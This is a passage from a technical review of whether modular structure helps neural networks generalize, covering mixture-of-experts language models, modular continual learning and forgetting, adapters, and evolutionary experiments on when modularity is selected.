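The paper also proves that a one-layer mixture can be too narrow to detect whether two points in a graph share a neighbour, however many experts it has. The limit comes from attention, which must compress information about the graph into a list of numbers before any expert can act on it, and the length of that list depends on the model's width. A dense model of the same width would face the same limit, so the theorem shows a disadvantage of being narrow rather than of dividing the work among experts. The mixture is narrower because the two models are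 matched on total parameters. With 64 experts, it has about an eighth of the dense model's width.

When Jelassi and colleagues instead compared models that predicted text equally well, mixture-of-experts models were better at factual questions and about equal at reasoning. This makes it doubtful that using experts in itself harms reasoning, but it is not evidence that using them helps.

Nakamura and colleagues varied the number of experts from 8 to 256 while training every model on 125 billion tokens. Adding experts always improved prediction of the training text. Accuracy also kept rising on TriviaQA, which tests factual knowledge, and on HellaSwag, where the model chooses a plausible continuation of a passage. On GSM8K, a set of math word problems, accuracy rose and then fell. Among models with many active parameters, less sparse ones did better at mathematics and programming. Neither reinforcement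 learning nor majority voting over 128 answers removed the pattern.

The amount of data is a likely cause. Mathematical accuracy peaked at about 20 training tokens per parameter, or about 6 billion total parameters for this dataset. Adding experts beyond that point leaves too little data for each one. The researchers expect that more data could shift the best design back towards sparser models.

Studies also differ on which tasks test recall and which test reasoning. Jelassi and colleagues count HellaSwag as a reasoning task, while Nakamura and colleagues count it as a memorization task.

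There is less evidence on unfamiliar kinds of text. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) found that mixture-of-experts models overfit more than dense models when training repeats the same data. Losses on held-out text from many domains largely followed the same trends, so using experts did not obviously help with a change of domain.

### New combinations of rules

Few studies test these models on combinations deliberately left out of training. *Sparse Mixture-of-Experts for Compositional Generalization* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) did so with a symbolic version of Raven's puzzles. Each puzzle combined up to eight rules, and training left out a quarter of the possible combinations. The transformers had eight experts per layer, and between one and eight of them ran for each token.

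Running one expert gave the worst accuracy on new combinations at every level of difficulty. From four rules upwards, the best number of experts rose roughly in line with the number of rules. Harder puzzles therefore benefit from more active experts, and the researchers hypothesize that each expert had learned a rule. But running more experts also means more computation per token, and the results on the ordinary test set showed similar trends, so the experiment doesn't show that experts help with recombination.

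They also changed the number of active experts in Mixtral, a model trained to use two of eight. The task was to write a short text that displays several language skills at once, such as particular figures of speech. With four skills, Mixtral never got full marks using two experts, but did 20% of the time using four. One success in five attempts would give the reported standard error of 20 percentage points, so the difference may come from a single text. With one or two skills, Mixtral always got full marks using the usual two experts, and did so at most 20% of the time using any other number tested.

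### Experts that can work without the others

Wang and colleagues isolated the effect of modularity by keeping the size of a mixture fixed and changing only how it divides the work. Their method, EMO, trains groups of experts that can be used separately. It averages the router's probabilities over a whole document and forms a pool from the $d$ experts with the highest averages. The router must then choose each token's eight experts from that pool. Documents usually stick to one subject, so experts that are used together tend to specialize in related material, even without subject labels. The value of $d$ varies randomly during training so that the model doesn't depend on a particular pool size.

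After this change, the groups of tokens in the model's routing corresponded to topics such as health, news reporting and US politics, and tokens from the same document mostly fell into the same group. When the researchers kept only the 25% of experts most relevant to a subject, accuracy fell by about 1 percentage point, compared with about 10 points for the standard mixture. When they kept 12.5%, it fell by about 3 points, compared with about 15 for the standard mixture.

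But the more modular model was not better overall. The table shows the percentage scores of the two full models after training on a trillion tokens.

| Test | Standard mixture | EMO |
|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tests | 63.9 | 63.1 |
| Five tests with written answers | 59.7 | 57.9 |
| MMLU | 42.4 | 42.8 |
| MMLU-Pro, a harder version | 19.3 | 18.5 |
| GSM8K | 13.9 | 12.0 |

The paper describes these results as matching, which is fair for a method meant to save memory. But the results don't support the idea that cleaner modules generalize better. None of the tests holds out combinations of subjects, such as legal questions that require statistics, where separate groups of experts might be most useful. In a first attempt at recombination, the researchers trained a group of 32 experts further and put it back into the full model. The full model improved, but still performed worse than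 the group on its own.

Experts can be partly separable without such training. *PreMoE* (2025) pruned DeepSeek-R1 to 50% sparsity, tailoring the pruning to particular subjects. The table shows the model's accuracy on four parts of MMLU-Pro.

| Subject of the questions | Full model | Cut for mathematics | Cut for code | Cut for science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 92.4% | 92.8% | 89.6% | 88.8% |
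| Chemistry | 90.4% | 75.9% | 48.7% | 89.8% |
| Health | 75.5% | 32.7% | 34.7% | 66.7% |
| Law | 67.2% | 29.2% | 27.7% | 39.0% |

Law evidently needs different parts of the model from mathematics or code. Mathematics scores held up after every cut, perhaps because code and science use many of the same parts. A model cut for general use scored 35.4% on law, but 66.7% when the examples used to choose which parts to keep covered more subjects, so the low scores don't mean that half the model is too small for many subjects at once.

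### Groups of neurons in dense models

Dense language models also contain groups of neurons that tend to be active together. In *Unlocking Emergent Modularity in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Huang and Fu (2023) tested whether using these groups as experts improves generalization. They clustered the neurons in one or two feed-forward layers of a trained dense model by their input weights, typically into 64 groups. A group's routing score was the average input to its neurons, so the method added no parameters. During further training on a new task, only the 16 or 32 groups with the highest scores were active for each token.

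On eight language tasks, average scores rose from 84.35 to 85.09 for BERT-Large and from 84.61 to 85.45 for GPT2-XL. The models also did better on other datasets for the same kinds of task, and for GPT2-XL the average rank among nine methods there improved from 5.61 to 3.88. In a test where T5, another language model, learned six tasks together, the average score rose from 65.73 to 73.29. In a test where T5 trained on two datasets about whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy on four datasets from other domains rose from 51.65% to about 53.2%.

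The model has the same parameters with and without the groups, so size can't explain these gains. Sparse activation alone doesn't explain them either, because assigning neurons to groups at random gave slightly worse results than ordinary training. This is some of the most direct evidence that modular structure in a language model can help when the domain changes, though the gains were mostly small and none of the tests required new combinations of familiar parts.

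The benefit came from training with modules rather than using them at test time. When Qiu and colleagues trained a model with the groups and then converted it back into an ordinary dense model, it kept almost all of its advantage. Dividing an ordinarily trained model into groups only for the test gave no average improvement. The researchers suggest that switching off less relevant neurons during training keeps them from interfering with what the model learns. Dividing too many layers also hurt performance. In GPT2-XL, dividing every second layer lowered the average score on five tasks from 78.87 to 78.17.

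## Forgetting when tasks are learned in sequence

Most of the networks discussed so far were trained on all their tasks together. A network that learns tasks one after another often loses its ability to do the earlier ones, because gradient descent changes whichever weights reduce the error on the current task, even if an earlier task depends on them. Tasks easily come to depend on the same weights because information about each task tends to spread across many of them, as *Diffusion-based neuromodulation can eliminate catastrophic forgetting in simple neural networks* points out.

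Suppose a network calculates the force a robot arm should apply as $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$. The network first learns to push a cup, with the input (1, 1) and a correct force of 4. Starting from zero, gradient descent raises both weights to 2. The network then learns to lift the cup, with the input (1, 0) and a correct force of 3. The second input is 0, so only $w_1$ changes, from 2 to 3. For pushing, the network now calculates a force of 5 instead of 4.

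If each task has its own weights, learning to lift doesn't change how the network pushes. But the separate lifting module starts with a force of 0, while the shared network started with 2 because part of what it had learned about pushing also applied to lifting. This benefit is called transfer, and separating the weights removes it along with the interference.

In this example, the shared network can learn to lift without forgetting how to push. The weights 3 and 1 give the right force for both tasks, and the network can find them if its training on lifting also includes examples of pushing. This remedy, called replay, mixes stored examples of old tasks into the training for new ones. It works without modules but requires access to old data.

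### Summer and winter foods

In *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* (Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune, 2015), simulated organisms live for three years, each with a five-day summer and a five-day winter. Each season has its own four foods, two nutritious and two poisonous. The organism meets each food once a day and either eats or ignores it. The poisonous foods differ from one lifetime to the next, so every organism has to learn which they are. An organism that remembers the summer foods when summer returns doesn't have to taste the poisonous ones again.

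A small network controlled each organism. It had one input per food and two more for reward and punishment. Evolution shaped the wiring over 20,000 generations, and a local learning rule changed the connections during each lifetime. Some neurons could turn this learning up or down in particular connections, a mechanism called neuromodulation. Selection favoured performance alone in one version of the experiment, and both performance and fewer connections in the other. Earlier work had found that selecting for fewer connections made evolved networks more modular.

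The table compares the two versions, each with 100 runs. Performance is 1 for an organism that eats all the nutritious food and nothing else, and 0.5 for one that eats everything or nothing.

| | Performance alone | With connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of connections | 82 | 35.5 |
| Networks with a separate module for reward signals | 4% | 31% |
| Median performance | 0.78 | 0.94 |
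| Same, with memory wiped after every season | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Same, without neuromodulation | 0.70 | 0.72 |

Ellefsen and colleagues measured retention only in the 50 best runs with the connection cost and the 50 best without it, because a network that never learns anything has nothing to forget. They gave each network 50 days of winter foods and then 20 days of summer foods. Networks that evolved with the connection cost remembered more about the winter foods and learned the summer foods better. In a separate count over 80 simulated lifetimes, the two groups forgot a season's foods about equally often, but the networks with the connection cost had learned more, so they forgot a smaller share of what they had learned.

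In the memory-wipe experiment, new networks evolved with their learned connections reset to random values at every change of season. The cost then made no difference, which suggests that it normally helps through memory. But networks with the cost did only 0.03 better when they could remember. Networks without the cost did much better when they couldn't remember, so most of the original gap between the two groups seems to come from old associations interfering with new ones.

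It is less clear that modularity was responsible. The connection cost also more than halved the number of connections, and Ellefsen and colleagues accept that sparsity may reduce forgetting. Performance correlated with both modularity and sparsity. Networks with a separate reward module did better than those without one (0.87 against 0.80), but 31 of the 35 networks with such a module came from the version with the connection cost. A better test would compare networks that are equally sparse but differ in modularity.

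Modular wiring alone wasn't enough. Without neuromodulation, the connection cost still made networks more modular, but networks learned little with or without the cost. The task also gave summer and winter foods separate inputs, which made the two seasons easy to keep apart.

### Freezing old modules and adding new ones

Designers of gradient-trained networks can switch learning off directly by freezing the modules trained on earlier tasks. Later training then can't overwrite those modules, and the problem becomes choosing which of them to reuse for a new task.

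Veniat, Denoyer and Ranzato (2020), in *Efficient Continual Learning with Modular Networks and Task-Driven Priors*, built an image classifier with seven layers of modules. For each new task, the system finds the most similar earlier task, the one whose features best classify the new images. It then tries seven arrangements, which keep different numbers of the earlier task's lower layers and add new modules above them. It trains only the new modules and keeps the arrangement that does best on validation data. An unrestricted search over ten modules in each of seven layers would cover 10 million arrangements.

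They tested the system on five sequences of five or six tasks, and the first table shows averages over these sequences. "Change on earlier tasks" is the accuracy on each task at the end of the sequence minus the accuracy just after learning it, in percentage points.

| Method | Final accuracy | Change on earlier tasks | Memory (MB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate network for each task | 58% | 0 | 14.1 |
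| One network, no protection | 19% | −31 | 2.4 |
| Frozen network, new output layer for each task | 48% | 0 | 2.5 |
| Penalty on changing important weights (online EWC) | 43% | −7 | 7.3 |
| Replay | 44% | −10 | 13.1 |
| New network for each task, linked to all old ones | 57% | 0 | 48.2 |
| Selected modules | 64% | 0 | 11.6 |

The next table shows transfer to the last task in each sequence, as the percentage-point difference from a new network trained on that task alone. In four sequences, the last task was a variant of the first.

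| Method | Same task, less data | Same task, more data | New background colour | Shuffled labels | Unrelated task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network, no protection | 1 | −13 | −3 | −1 | −14 |
| Frozen network, new output layer | 35 | −28 | −21 | 33 | −42 |
| Online EWC | 33 | −31 | 27 | 29 | −43 |
| Replay | 0 | −24 | 0 | 13 | −20 |
| New network linked to old ones | 29 | −17 | 10 | 25 | −15 |
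| Selected modules | 36 | 1 | 2 | 33 | −1 |

The frozen network forgot nothing but was less accurate than separate networks, because features learned for the first task suited few of the others. The modular system reused old modules when they helped and mostly avoided harm when they didn't, but it needed about five times as much training computation as separate networks.

Its one weak result was on the task with a new background colour, which needs a new first layer under the old upper layers. The search doesn't allow that arrangement. A network that relearned only its first layer for each task gained 35 points on this task. As with the layouts for visual questions, the system depended on the designers' guess about how tasks would differ.

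Reuse mattered more in a sequence of 100 tasks, many of which had only 25 training images. The modular system reached 75% accuracy with 102 MB of memory, compared with 57% and 244 MB for separate networks. A network with no protection against forgetting reached 20%.

Replay may have done poorly partly because of its settings. Ostapenko, Rodríguez and colleagues tested both methods on the same five kinds of sequence in *Continual Learning via Local Module Composition* (2021), and the modular system's lead over replay shrank from about 20 points to less than 4. They changed both the networks and the way of choosing the amount of replay data, so it's hard to say which change mattered.

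### When nobody names the task

Veniat and colleagues' system was given the name of the task with every test image and used it to look up the right modules. Ostapenko and colleagues also tested systems that had to work out which modules to use from the image alone. The table shows average accuracy over the five short sequences.

| System | Told the task | Not told the task |
|---|---|---|
| Stored arrangement for each task (Veniat and colleagues) | 65% | 38% |
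| Frozen modules with a learned router | 63% | 25% |
| Modules that score their own inputs | 65% | 63% |
| Replay | 62% | 58% |

The second row shows forgetting in the router. When the system was given the task's identity, it used a separate router for each task. Without that information, it used a single router for all tasks, and accuracy on earlier tasks fell by 34 to 42 points as it learned new ones. The old modules were still there, but the router no longer selected them correctly. *MoB* (2025) describes the same flaw in mixtures of experts, where learning to route a second task changes the weights that routed the first.

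Ostapenko and colleagues' own system, in the third row, has no central router. Each module in the main layers has a small network trained to reconstruct the module's input from its output. A small error means the input resembles the module's training data, so the module gets more weight. If the error is unusually large for every module in a layer, the system adds a new module. Since each small network belongs to one module, the system can freeze the two together.

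The self-scoring system worked less well with many modules. On the 100-task sequence, it reached 64% with 32 modules, while the stored-arrangement system reached 69% with 142. Some versions of the self-scoring system with more modules did worse, probably because there were more wrong modules to choose from. *Scaling Continual Learning to 300+ Tasks with Bi-Level Routing Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) proposes choosing in two stages, first among routers and then among experts, with one extra expert that all tasks share.

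### A theory of experts and forgetting

Li, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Theory on Mixture-of-Experts in Continual Learning*, derived formulas for forgetting in linear models. In each round, one of $N$ tasks arrives at random, with $s$ examples of $d$ inputs each. Because $s$ is smaller than $d$, many solutions fit the examples, and training moves the expert to the nearest one. With a single expert, the expected error over all tasks after $T$ rounds is

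$$\frac{r^T}{N}\sum_{n} \lVert w_n \rVert^2 + \frac{1-r^T}{N^2}\sum_{n \neq n'} \lVert w_n - w_{n'} \rVert^2, \qquad r = 1 - \frac{s}{d},$$

where $w_n$ is the correct solution for task $n$. The first term is what the expert has yet to learn. If $s$ is half of $d$, this term shrinks to a thousandth of its initial size in ten rounds. The other term is interference, which grows towards the average squared difference between two randomly drawn tasks. More training can't remove it.

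When there are more experts than tasks, a router sends each arriving task to one expert. After an exploration period proportional to the number of experts, each expert settles on one task and later rounds cause no more forgetting. The forgetting from exploration remains, but the average falls as it is taken over more rounds. If exploration takes 100 rounds, average forgetting after 1,000 rounds is about a tenth of what it was after 100. Adding more experts than needed only prolongs exploration.

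The router also has to stop learning at some point. Once the experts stop changing, only the load-balancing penalty still affects the router, and it gradually evens out the experts' scores until the router sends tasks to the wrong experts. In simulations with six tasks, errors fell almost to zero when router training stopped in time, but kept fluctuating widely when it didn't. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in deep networks trained on small photographs.

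The theory assumes that the same tasks recur, each with a recognizable signal in its inputs. If each task appears only once, the router has much less opportunity to explore. Sending each task to several experts might reduce forgetting further, but it could also separate similar tasks that would have helped one another.

Whether separation matters may also depend on how the networks are trained. In *Dimensionality Controls When Modularity Helps in Continual Learning*, Korte, Adriano and colleagues (2026) trained recurrent networks on one task, then another, then the first again. With large initial weights, a network with a module for each task performed much like a single network. With small initial weights, which make networks learn more compact internal representations, the modular network kept dissimilar tasks apart and let similar ones overlap, but the single network did not.

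### Adapters and experts in language models

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a common way to add separate parts to a large language model. It freezes a weight matrix and adds to it the product of two much smaller matrices, which together are called an adapter. For a 1,280 by 1,280 weight matrix, a rank-8 adapter has 20,480 parameters, while the matrix itself has 1.6 million.

If every task keeps its own adapter and the system loads the right one, old tasks are protected from forgetting for the same reason as with frozen modules. *Mixtures of SubExperts for Large Language Continual Learning* (2025) lists the drawbacks: growing storage, loading weights for each task, and interference when tasks reuse one another's adapters. Adding adapters together also brings back forgetting. If one adapter raises a weight by 0.5 and the next lowers it by 0.5, the two changes cancel out.

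LoRA alone doesn't prevent forgetting. In *Low-Rank Adapters Initialization via Gradient Surgery for Continual Learning*, Pasquali, Barros and colleagues (2026) found that forgetting depends on how much the gradients of successive tasks conflict. They set an adapter's starting weights by combining gradients from the new task with gradients from stored examples of old ones. This reduced forgetting compared with ordinary LoRA, but it relies on the stored examples as well as the adapters.

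*GAIN* (2026) compares LoRA with and without replay as GPT-2 Large, an older language model, learns a series of subject areas. Without replay, LoRA's forgetting score was +11.7%. Replaying 16 stored sequences per earlier area changed the score to −13.7%, meaning that performance on the earlier areas improved, but it slightly reduced improvement on new areas, from 24.3% to 22.4%. LoRA trained 737,000 parameters in this test, the size of one adapter for the whole model, so the areas seem to have shared an adapter. The result shows that replay can prevent forgetting in a shared adapter, but not that it works better than separate adapters. The paper's own method, which rescales what the model already computes instead of adding to it, had a forgetting score of −13.4% without any stored data.

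Adapters can also overlap less without being fully separate. *JumpLoRA* (Dragomir, Pintilie and colleagues, 2026) learns a sparse update for each new task so that the updates interfere less. Adding this sparsity improved an existing method that uses one adapter per task, which fits Ellefsen and colleagues' suspicion that sparsity itself may help.

Much of a language model remains shared even when it uses experts. Every token passes through the same attention layers, which *Multi-Head Attention as a Source of Catastrophic Forgetting in MoE Transformers* (2026) identifies as a source of forgetting. Freezing the experts would not protect those layers.

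### Keeping parts and recombining them

A system that forgets nothing can still fail on new combinations. Ostapenko and colleagues trained networks on five tasks in turn, and in each task the network had to tell two handwritten digits apart. Each task had its own combination of digit colour and background colour, which both digits shared, so colour gave no clue to the answer. The test covered all 25 pairings of digit pairs with colour combinations.

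The stored-arrangement system and a monolithic network protected by EWC both avoided forgetting, but they did clearly worse on unseen pairings than the system whose modules score their own inputs. When the digits 0 and 1 appeared with their two colours swapped, the stored-arrangement system was 24% less accurate. It looked up modules by task, so it kept using those trained on the original colours. The self-scoring system could choose modules that suited the new colours, but even it did poorly without a training phase in which new modules learn to produce outputs that later modules recognize.

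In *Benchmarking World Models for Continual Learning on Compositional Tasks*, Zhou, Watson and colleagues (2026) measured both forgetting and reuse. They trained world models, which predict the results of a simulated robot's actions, on sequences that end with a new combination of earlier tasks. In one sequence, the tasks are to move a cube from a red bin to a blue one, from yellow to blue, from red to purple, and finally from yellow to purple. Their reuse score measures how much faster a model learns the final task than it would from scratch.

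The modular model adds three experts for each task, freezes the old ones and learns how to weight them all. Averaged over six sequences, its forgetting score was 3.9, against 35.0 for a comparable monolithic model with no protection against forgetting. But the two models' reuse scores were similar (36.2 and 38.1), so modules almost eliminated forgetting without making the new combination any faster to learn. The reduction in forgetting also depended on a frozen image encoder that had already trained on demonstrations of every task. When the encoder had to learn during the sequence, the modular model did no better than the monolithic one, presumably because the format of the frozen experts' inputs kept changing.

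The modular model reused its old experts. On the final task of the bin sequence, it did nearly as well with only the old experts as with all its experts, but poorly with only the new ones. The monolithic model could reuse its earlier learning about as well as the modular model, but it overwrote that learning in the process. Among the conventional methods that Zhou and colleagues tested on monolithic models, replay gave the best reuse and roughly halved the forgetting.

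Less forgetting and better recombination therefore come from different properties. A network avoids forgetting if later training leaves the old weights unchanged or keeps rehearsing the old tasks. A collection of separate networks, one for each task, forgets nothing but can't recombine what it has learned. Csordás and colleagues' network for shuffled images also protected its old weights, yet its tasks shared few weights in the later layers. Recombination needs parts that work in more than one task and a way to select them for combinations not seen in training. Redhardt and colleagues' perceptrons handled new combinations without any protection against forgetting, but they were trained on all their tasks together.

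Recombining still depends on remembering when tasks are learned in sequence, because a module has to retain what it learned until a later task uses it. Freezing a module preserves what it learned, but also prevents training on later tasks from improving it. If the robot arm's pushing module is frozen after practising only on cups, later training can't correct any errors it makes with boxes.

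## Whether better generalization can cause modularity to be selected

Even if modular networks handle new combinations better, training won't necessarily produce them for that reason, because the benefit appears on data that training doesn't use.

Suppose a robot arm has two actions and two objects. The correct forces are 3 for pushing a cup, 5 for pushing a box, 4 for lifting a cup and 6 for lifting a box, and training leaves out the last task. One solution is a lookup table that stores three numbers and returns 0 for anything else. Another is factored: it stores 0 for pushing, 1 for lifting, 3 for the cup and 5 for the box, and adds the two numbers that apply. Asked to lift a box, the table returns 0 and the factored solution returns 6. Both fit the training tasks exactly, and the training loss is

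$$L(\theta) = \sum_{i \in \text{training}} \big(f_\theta(x_i) - y_i\big)^2,$$

which has no term for lifting a box. Its gradient is zero at both solutions, so training that arrived at either one would stay there. If the correct force for lifting a box were 60 instead of 6, every training step would be exactly the same.

However, the starting point and the sharing of weights among tasks determine which of these solutions training reaches. Suppose a model has both kinds of weight, and its output is $u_{\text{action}} + v_{\text{object}} + w_{\text{pair}}$. Starting from zero, gradient descent in small steps reaches the nearest solution that fits the three tasks. That solution has weights of 5/3 for pushing, 4/3 for lifting, 4/3 for the cup, and 5/3 for the box, plus some memorized pairs to make up the difference. For lifting a box it gives 3, halfway between the table's answer and the right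 one. The right answer doesn't affect this result.

Modularity's benefit on new combinations can influence training only if some part of the training process scores it. Otherwise, modularity has to accompany some other property that the process rewards.

If training keeps supplying new combinations, it tests generalization without anyone planning it, because each combination is unseen when it first arrives. The lookup table gets it wrong and has to change, while the factored solution is already right and stays as it is. This often happens when a model reads a huge collection of text once. But it rewards generalization only to the kinds of combination that training eventually supplies, not to those the data systematically leave out.

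### When memorizing takes too much room

Limiting a network's size can make the solution that generalizes better also fit the training data better. Sixteen modules taken three at a time give 560 combinations. If training covers half of them, a lookup table needs 280 entries, whereas a factored solution needs 16 parts and a way to combine them. A network with room for only 100 entries can't memorize its training set, so the factored solution reaches a lower training loss. Even in a network large enough to memorize, a bias toward simple solutions could favor the factored one, and the number of neurons in Redhardt and colleagues' construction grows only linearly with the number of parts.

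But the factored solution isn't always the smaller one. With ten actions and ten objects, 19 well-chosen tasks determine all 100 outputs for a learner that adds a number for the action to a number for the object. A table of those 19 tasks takes 19 numbers, while the factored solution takes 20. With 81 training tasks, the table takes 81 numbers and the factored solution still takes 20. Training data can therefore be sufficient for generalization before the factored solution is smaller than a table.

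A small solution also doesn't have to be modular, since one part of a compact network can serve several functions. A network with spare capacity can keep duplicate parts, like the redundant adders that Csordás and colleagues found.

### Circuits that evolved under changing goals

When goals change during training, a learner that adapts quickly spends less time performing badly, so training rewards something closer to generalization. Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2008) tested this with simulated evolution in *Facilitated Variation*. They evolved logic circuits with four inputs, one output and up to twelve NAND gates, each of which outputs 0 only if both its inputs are 1. A 104-bit genome specified each circuit's wiring. Circuits that gave the right output for more of the 16 possible input combinations left more descendants, and random mutations altered the genomes over 100,000 generations.

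In some populations the goal was always

$$(x \text{ XOR } y) \text{ OR } (w \text{ XOR } z),$$

where XOR is true if its two inputs differ. In others the goal could switch every 20 generations between this function and two variants, each of which replaced one XOR with EQ, which is true if the inputs are equal. Replacing one XOR changes the right output for 8 of the 16 inputs, but it leaves the rest of the formula alone.

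Circuits evolved under the fixed goal had no modules, although the formula divides into three parts. The changing goals produced circuits with one module for $x$ and y, one for $w$ and $z$, and one that combined their outputs. When the goal switched, these circuits usually needed only one or two mutations to recover, and often did so within a single generation. Circuits evolved under the fixed goal needed about five times as many mutations and a dozen times as many generations when their goal changed.

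Parter and colleagues also evolved RNA molecules that had to fold into a given shape. The fixed goal was a clover leaf, and in the changing goals, an open loop replaced one of its hairpins. Every molecule that reaches such a shape is modular by definition, so only the circuit experiments can provide evidence that changing goals produce modular structure.

The researchers then mixed equal numbers of individuals from the two kinds of population and let them compete on goals that were new to both. Some goals combined familiar parts in a new way, as EQ for both pairs of inputs would after the three goals above. On these, descendants of the changing-goal populations took over in about 75% of circuit runs and 68% of RNA runs. When one part of the goal was unfamiliar, such as an AND in place of an XOR, they still took over in about 70% of circuit runs but had no advantage in RNA runs. When the goals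 were randomly chosen functions, circuits from either history were equally likely to win.

That is good evidence for a benefit specific to goals of the familiar form, though the benefit isn't overwhelming. The population that evolved under changing goals had no advantage in diversity either, because its genomes varied less than those of a fixed-goal population. The difference came from the effects of mutations. Compared with fixed-goal circuits, a mutation in circuits with a history of changing goals changed its own module's outputs slightly more (0.14 against 0.12, as a share of outputs) and other modules' outputs much less (0.01 against 0.04).

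The test also let populations keep evolving on the new goal, so it measured how fast they adapted, not whether they could meet the goal immediately.

The modular, adaptable circuits also usually had more gates than the goal required. When the researchers returned populations to a fixed goal and penalized extra gates, the circuits lost most of their capacity for useful variation within a few tens of generations. Here, pressure for small size worked against modularity. A non-modular circuit needs fewer gates when the goal never changes, and reusable parts save space only when the same system has to hold many combinations at once.

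### Adapting to past changes or to future ones

After every switch, selection in these experiments favoured lineages that adapted quickly to a goal from the same small set. It never scored a circuit on the new goals. The circuits did well on new combinations because a design that suited the old changes happened to suit the new ones too.

Selection for switching quickly between goals doesn't always produce modularity. Parter and colleagues note that some pairs of unrelated goals happen to have solutions only a few mutations apart. Populations that alternated between such goals were rewarded for switching quickly as strongly as any others, and they evolved to do so, but they didn't become modular and were generally poor at adapting to new goals.

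Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2017) found in *How evolution learns to generalise* that even related goals can lead mainly to memorization. They evolved gene networks that controlled the growth of an insect-like body with four parts, such as front wings, each with two useful forms. Selection alternated among only three of the eight bodies in the related class. They then held the connections between genes fixed, started the genes from random activity and recorded which bodies grew.

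| Conditions during evolution | Bodies that grew |
|---|---|
| New goal every 2 generations | One compromise that matched none of the three goals |
| New goal every 4 million generations | Only the first goal |
| New goal every 40,000 generations | All three goals, and three new combinations less often |
| Noise in the goals, or a penalty on strong connections | New combinations somewhat more often |
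| A penalty that removes connections | All eight |

No rate of switching between goals was enough by itself to produce the whole class. With moderate switching alone, the networks' match to the full class first improved and then got worse while their match to the three past goals kept improving, which is the usual pattern of overfitting. Adding the penalty that removed connections brought the error on the full class to zero, but the penalty had to be moderate. A penalty about twice as strong as the one in the main test prevented the networks from learning anything useful.

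So a penalty on connections finally produced generalization. It favoured networks that kept only the dependencies common to all the goals, which did not include dependencies between separate parts of the body. Ellefsen and colleagues used a similar penalty when they evolved organisms that learned which foods to eat in each season.

Altenberg (2005) argues that, in biology, the advantages people attribute to modularity really require the variations an organism can produce to line up with the directions in which selection favours change. Modularity may make this easier, but an organism whose modules divide its traits in the wrong places gains nothing. The random goals of Parter and colleagues fit this account because they didn't follow the circuits' division between the two pairs of inputs.

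### An attempt at a selection theorem

*Evolution of Modularity*, a post by John Wentworth, states the optimistic view as a general rule that modularity in a system evolves to match modularity in its environment. Its contrasting example is the ribosome, which builds proteins in cells. A ribosome's task hardly varies, and most of its pieces have no obvious function of their own.

CallumMcDougall and two co-authors tried to make such a rule precise in a series of posts on the discussion sites LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, including *Selection Theorems* (2022). A selection theorem would state the conditions under which an optimization process produces a certain kind of structure. They defined a change from loss $L_1$ to loss $L_2$ as modular if some network does well on $L_1$, another does well on $L_2$, and the two have identical parameters outside a single module.

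They argued that selection could favor modular networks because they adapt faster. After a change of goal, a non-modular network might have to adjust nearly all its parameters. If the relevant module holds a tenth of them, a modular network has to search a space with only a tenth as many dimensions. They guessed that, close to a solution, the time gradient descent needs grows at a rate somewhere between the square root of the number of dimensions and the number itself. On that guess, the modular network would adapt three to ten times as fast.

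One reader noted that a network often needs only a small share of its parameters to compute a function. Any two goals would then count as modularly related, because a designer could put every difference between them into that share and leave the idle parameters alone. The authors agreed that this was a problem. Another reader proposed that small independent parts should be easier to train than one large network. The reply was that the optimizer scores only the combined answer, so if one module works well and another works badly, the optimizer may alter the good one.

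Another objection concerns the set-up, in which the environment changes repeatedly. A microbe that may be born in either summer or winter doesn't need new mutations each season if its genome already lets it sense the season and switch behaviour. Repeated changes of season then select for a sensor and two stored responses, which needn't be separate modules that the microbe can recombine.

In 2005, Kashtan and Alon reported that small neural networks became modular when their goal alternated between detecting a pattern on the left *and* the right of a tiny image and detecting one on the left *or* the right. In the series' experiments, networks developed no modules under either fixed or alternating goals, at any mutation rate or population size tried. These experiments weren't an exact replication, because they used a simpler rule for choosing parents. They also didn't include logic circuits,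 so the failure doesn't directly undermine Parter and colleagues' results with circuits.

It did lead CallumMcDougall and the others to what seems to me the most important objection to their own argument.

If the same two goals alternate forever, selection can fine-tune a network to that particular switch. The best design is then whichever one needs the least change to switch between them, and a tangled design may need less than a modular one. One proposal is to draw goals from a large set with shared parts and never repeat one, so that such fine-tuning wouldn't help. Selection for handling past changes would then be much closer to selection for handling future ones.

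They also pointed to a 2013 experiment in which Clune, Mouret and Lipson evolved networks on the same image task under a single goal, with a penalty on connections. Those networks became modular and adapted faster than others when the goal changed once, but this faster adaptation did not cause the modularity to evolve.

### What changing goals do to gradient descent

Evolution compares whole lineages, so one that adapts quickly can replace one that adapts slowly. Gradient descent usually adjusts a single network and only ever lowers the current loss. Alternating goals still has a small effect beyond averaging them. Let $g_1$ and $g_2$ be the gradients of two tasks, and take one step of size $\eta$ on each. Averaged over the two possible orders, the total change in the weights is approximately

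$$-\eta\,(g_1 + g_2) + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\,\nabla (g_1 \cdot g_2).$$

The first term is ordinary training on both tasks. The second moves the weights towards places where the two gradients agree, so that progress on one task also helps the other. This second term is weak, because it shrinks with the square of the step size, and it disappears once the network fits both tasks. It also favors agreement between the training tasks, which entangled weights shared by both tasks can provide as well as a shared module can.

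One reader of the LessWrong series tested changing goals on a network trained by gradient descent. The network received two handwritten digits side by side and had to predict either their sum or a weighted sum $ax + by$, whose coefficients $a$ and $b$ changed during training. The reader then replaced one digit and measured how much the network's internal activity changed. If separate modules processed the two digits, much of the activity should stay the same. The relative change was about 0.68 with the fixed goal and 0.55 with the varying one. This effect is modest and comes from about four runs of each kind, and the reader wasn't satisfied with the measure. The varying goal also sometimes prevented the network from learning at all.

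### Scoring the learner on held-out examples

Meta-learning removes the original difficulty directly. The learner adapts to some examples of a task, and training then scores the adapted learner on others:

$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha \nabla L_{\text{adapt}}(\theta), \qquad \min_\theta\; L_{\text{held-out}}(\theta').$$

The gradient now depends on performance on examples the learner didn't adapt to. In the robot-arm example, each round of training could use new forces, with the learner adapting to three of the four tasks and being scored on the fourth. A lookup table would fail the fourth task every round, so training would move away from it.

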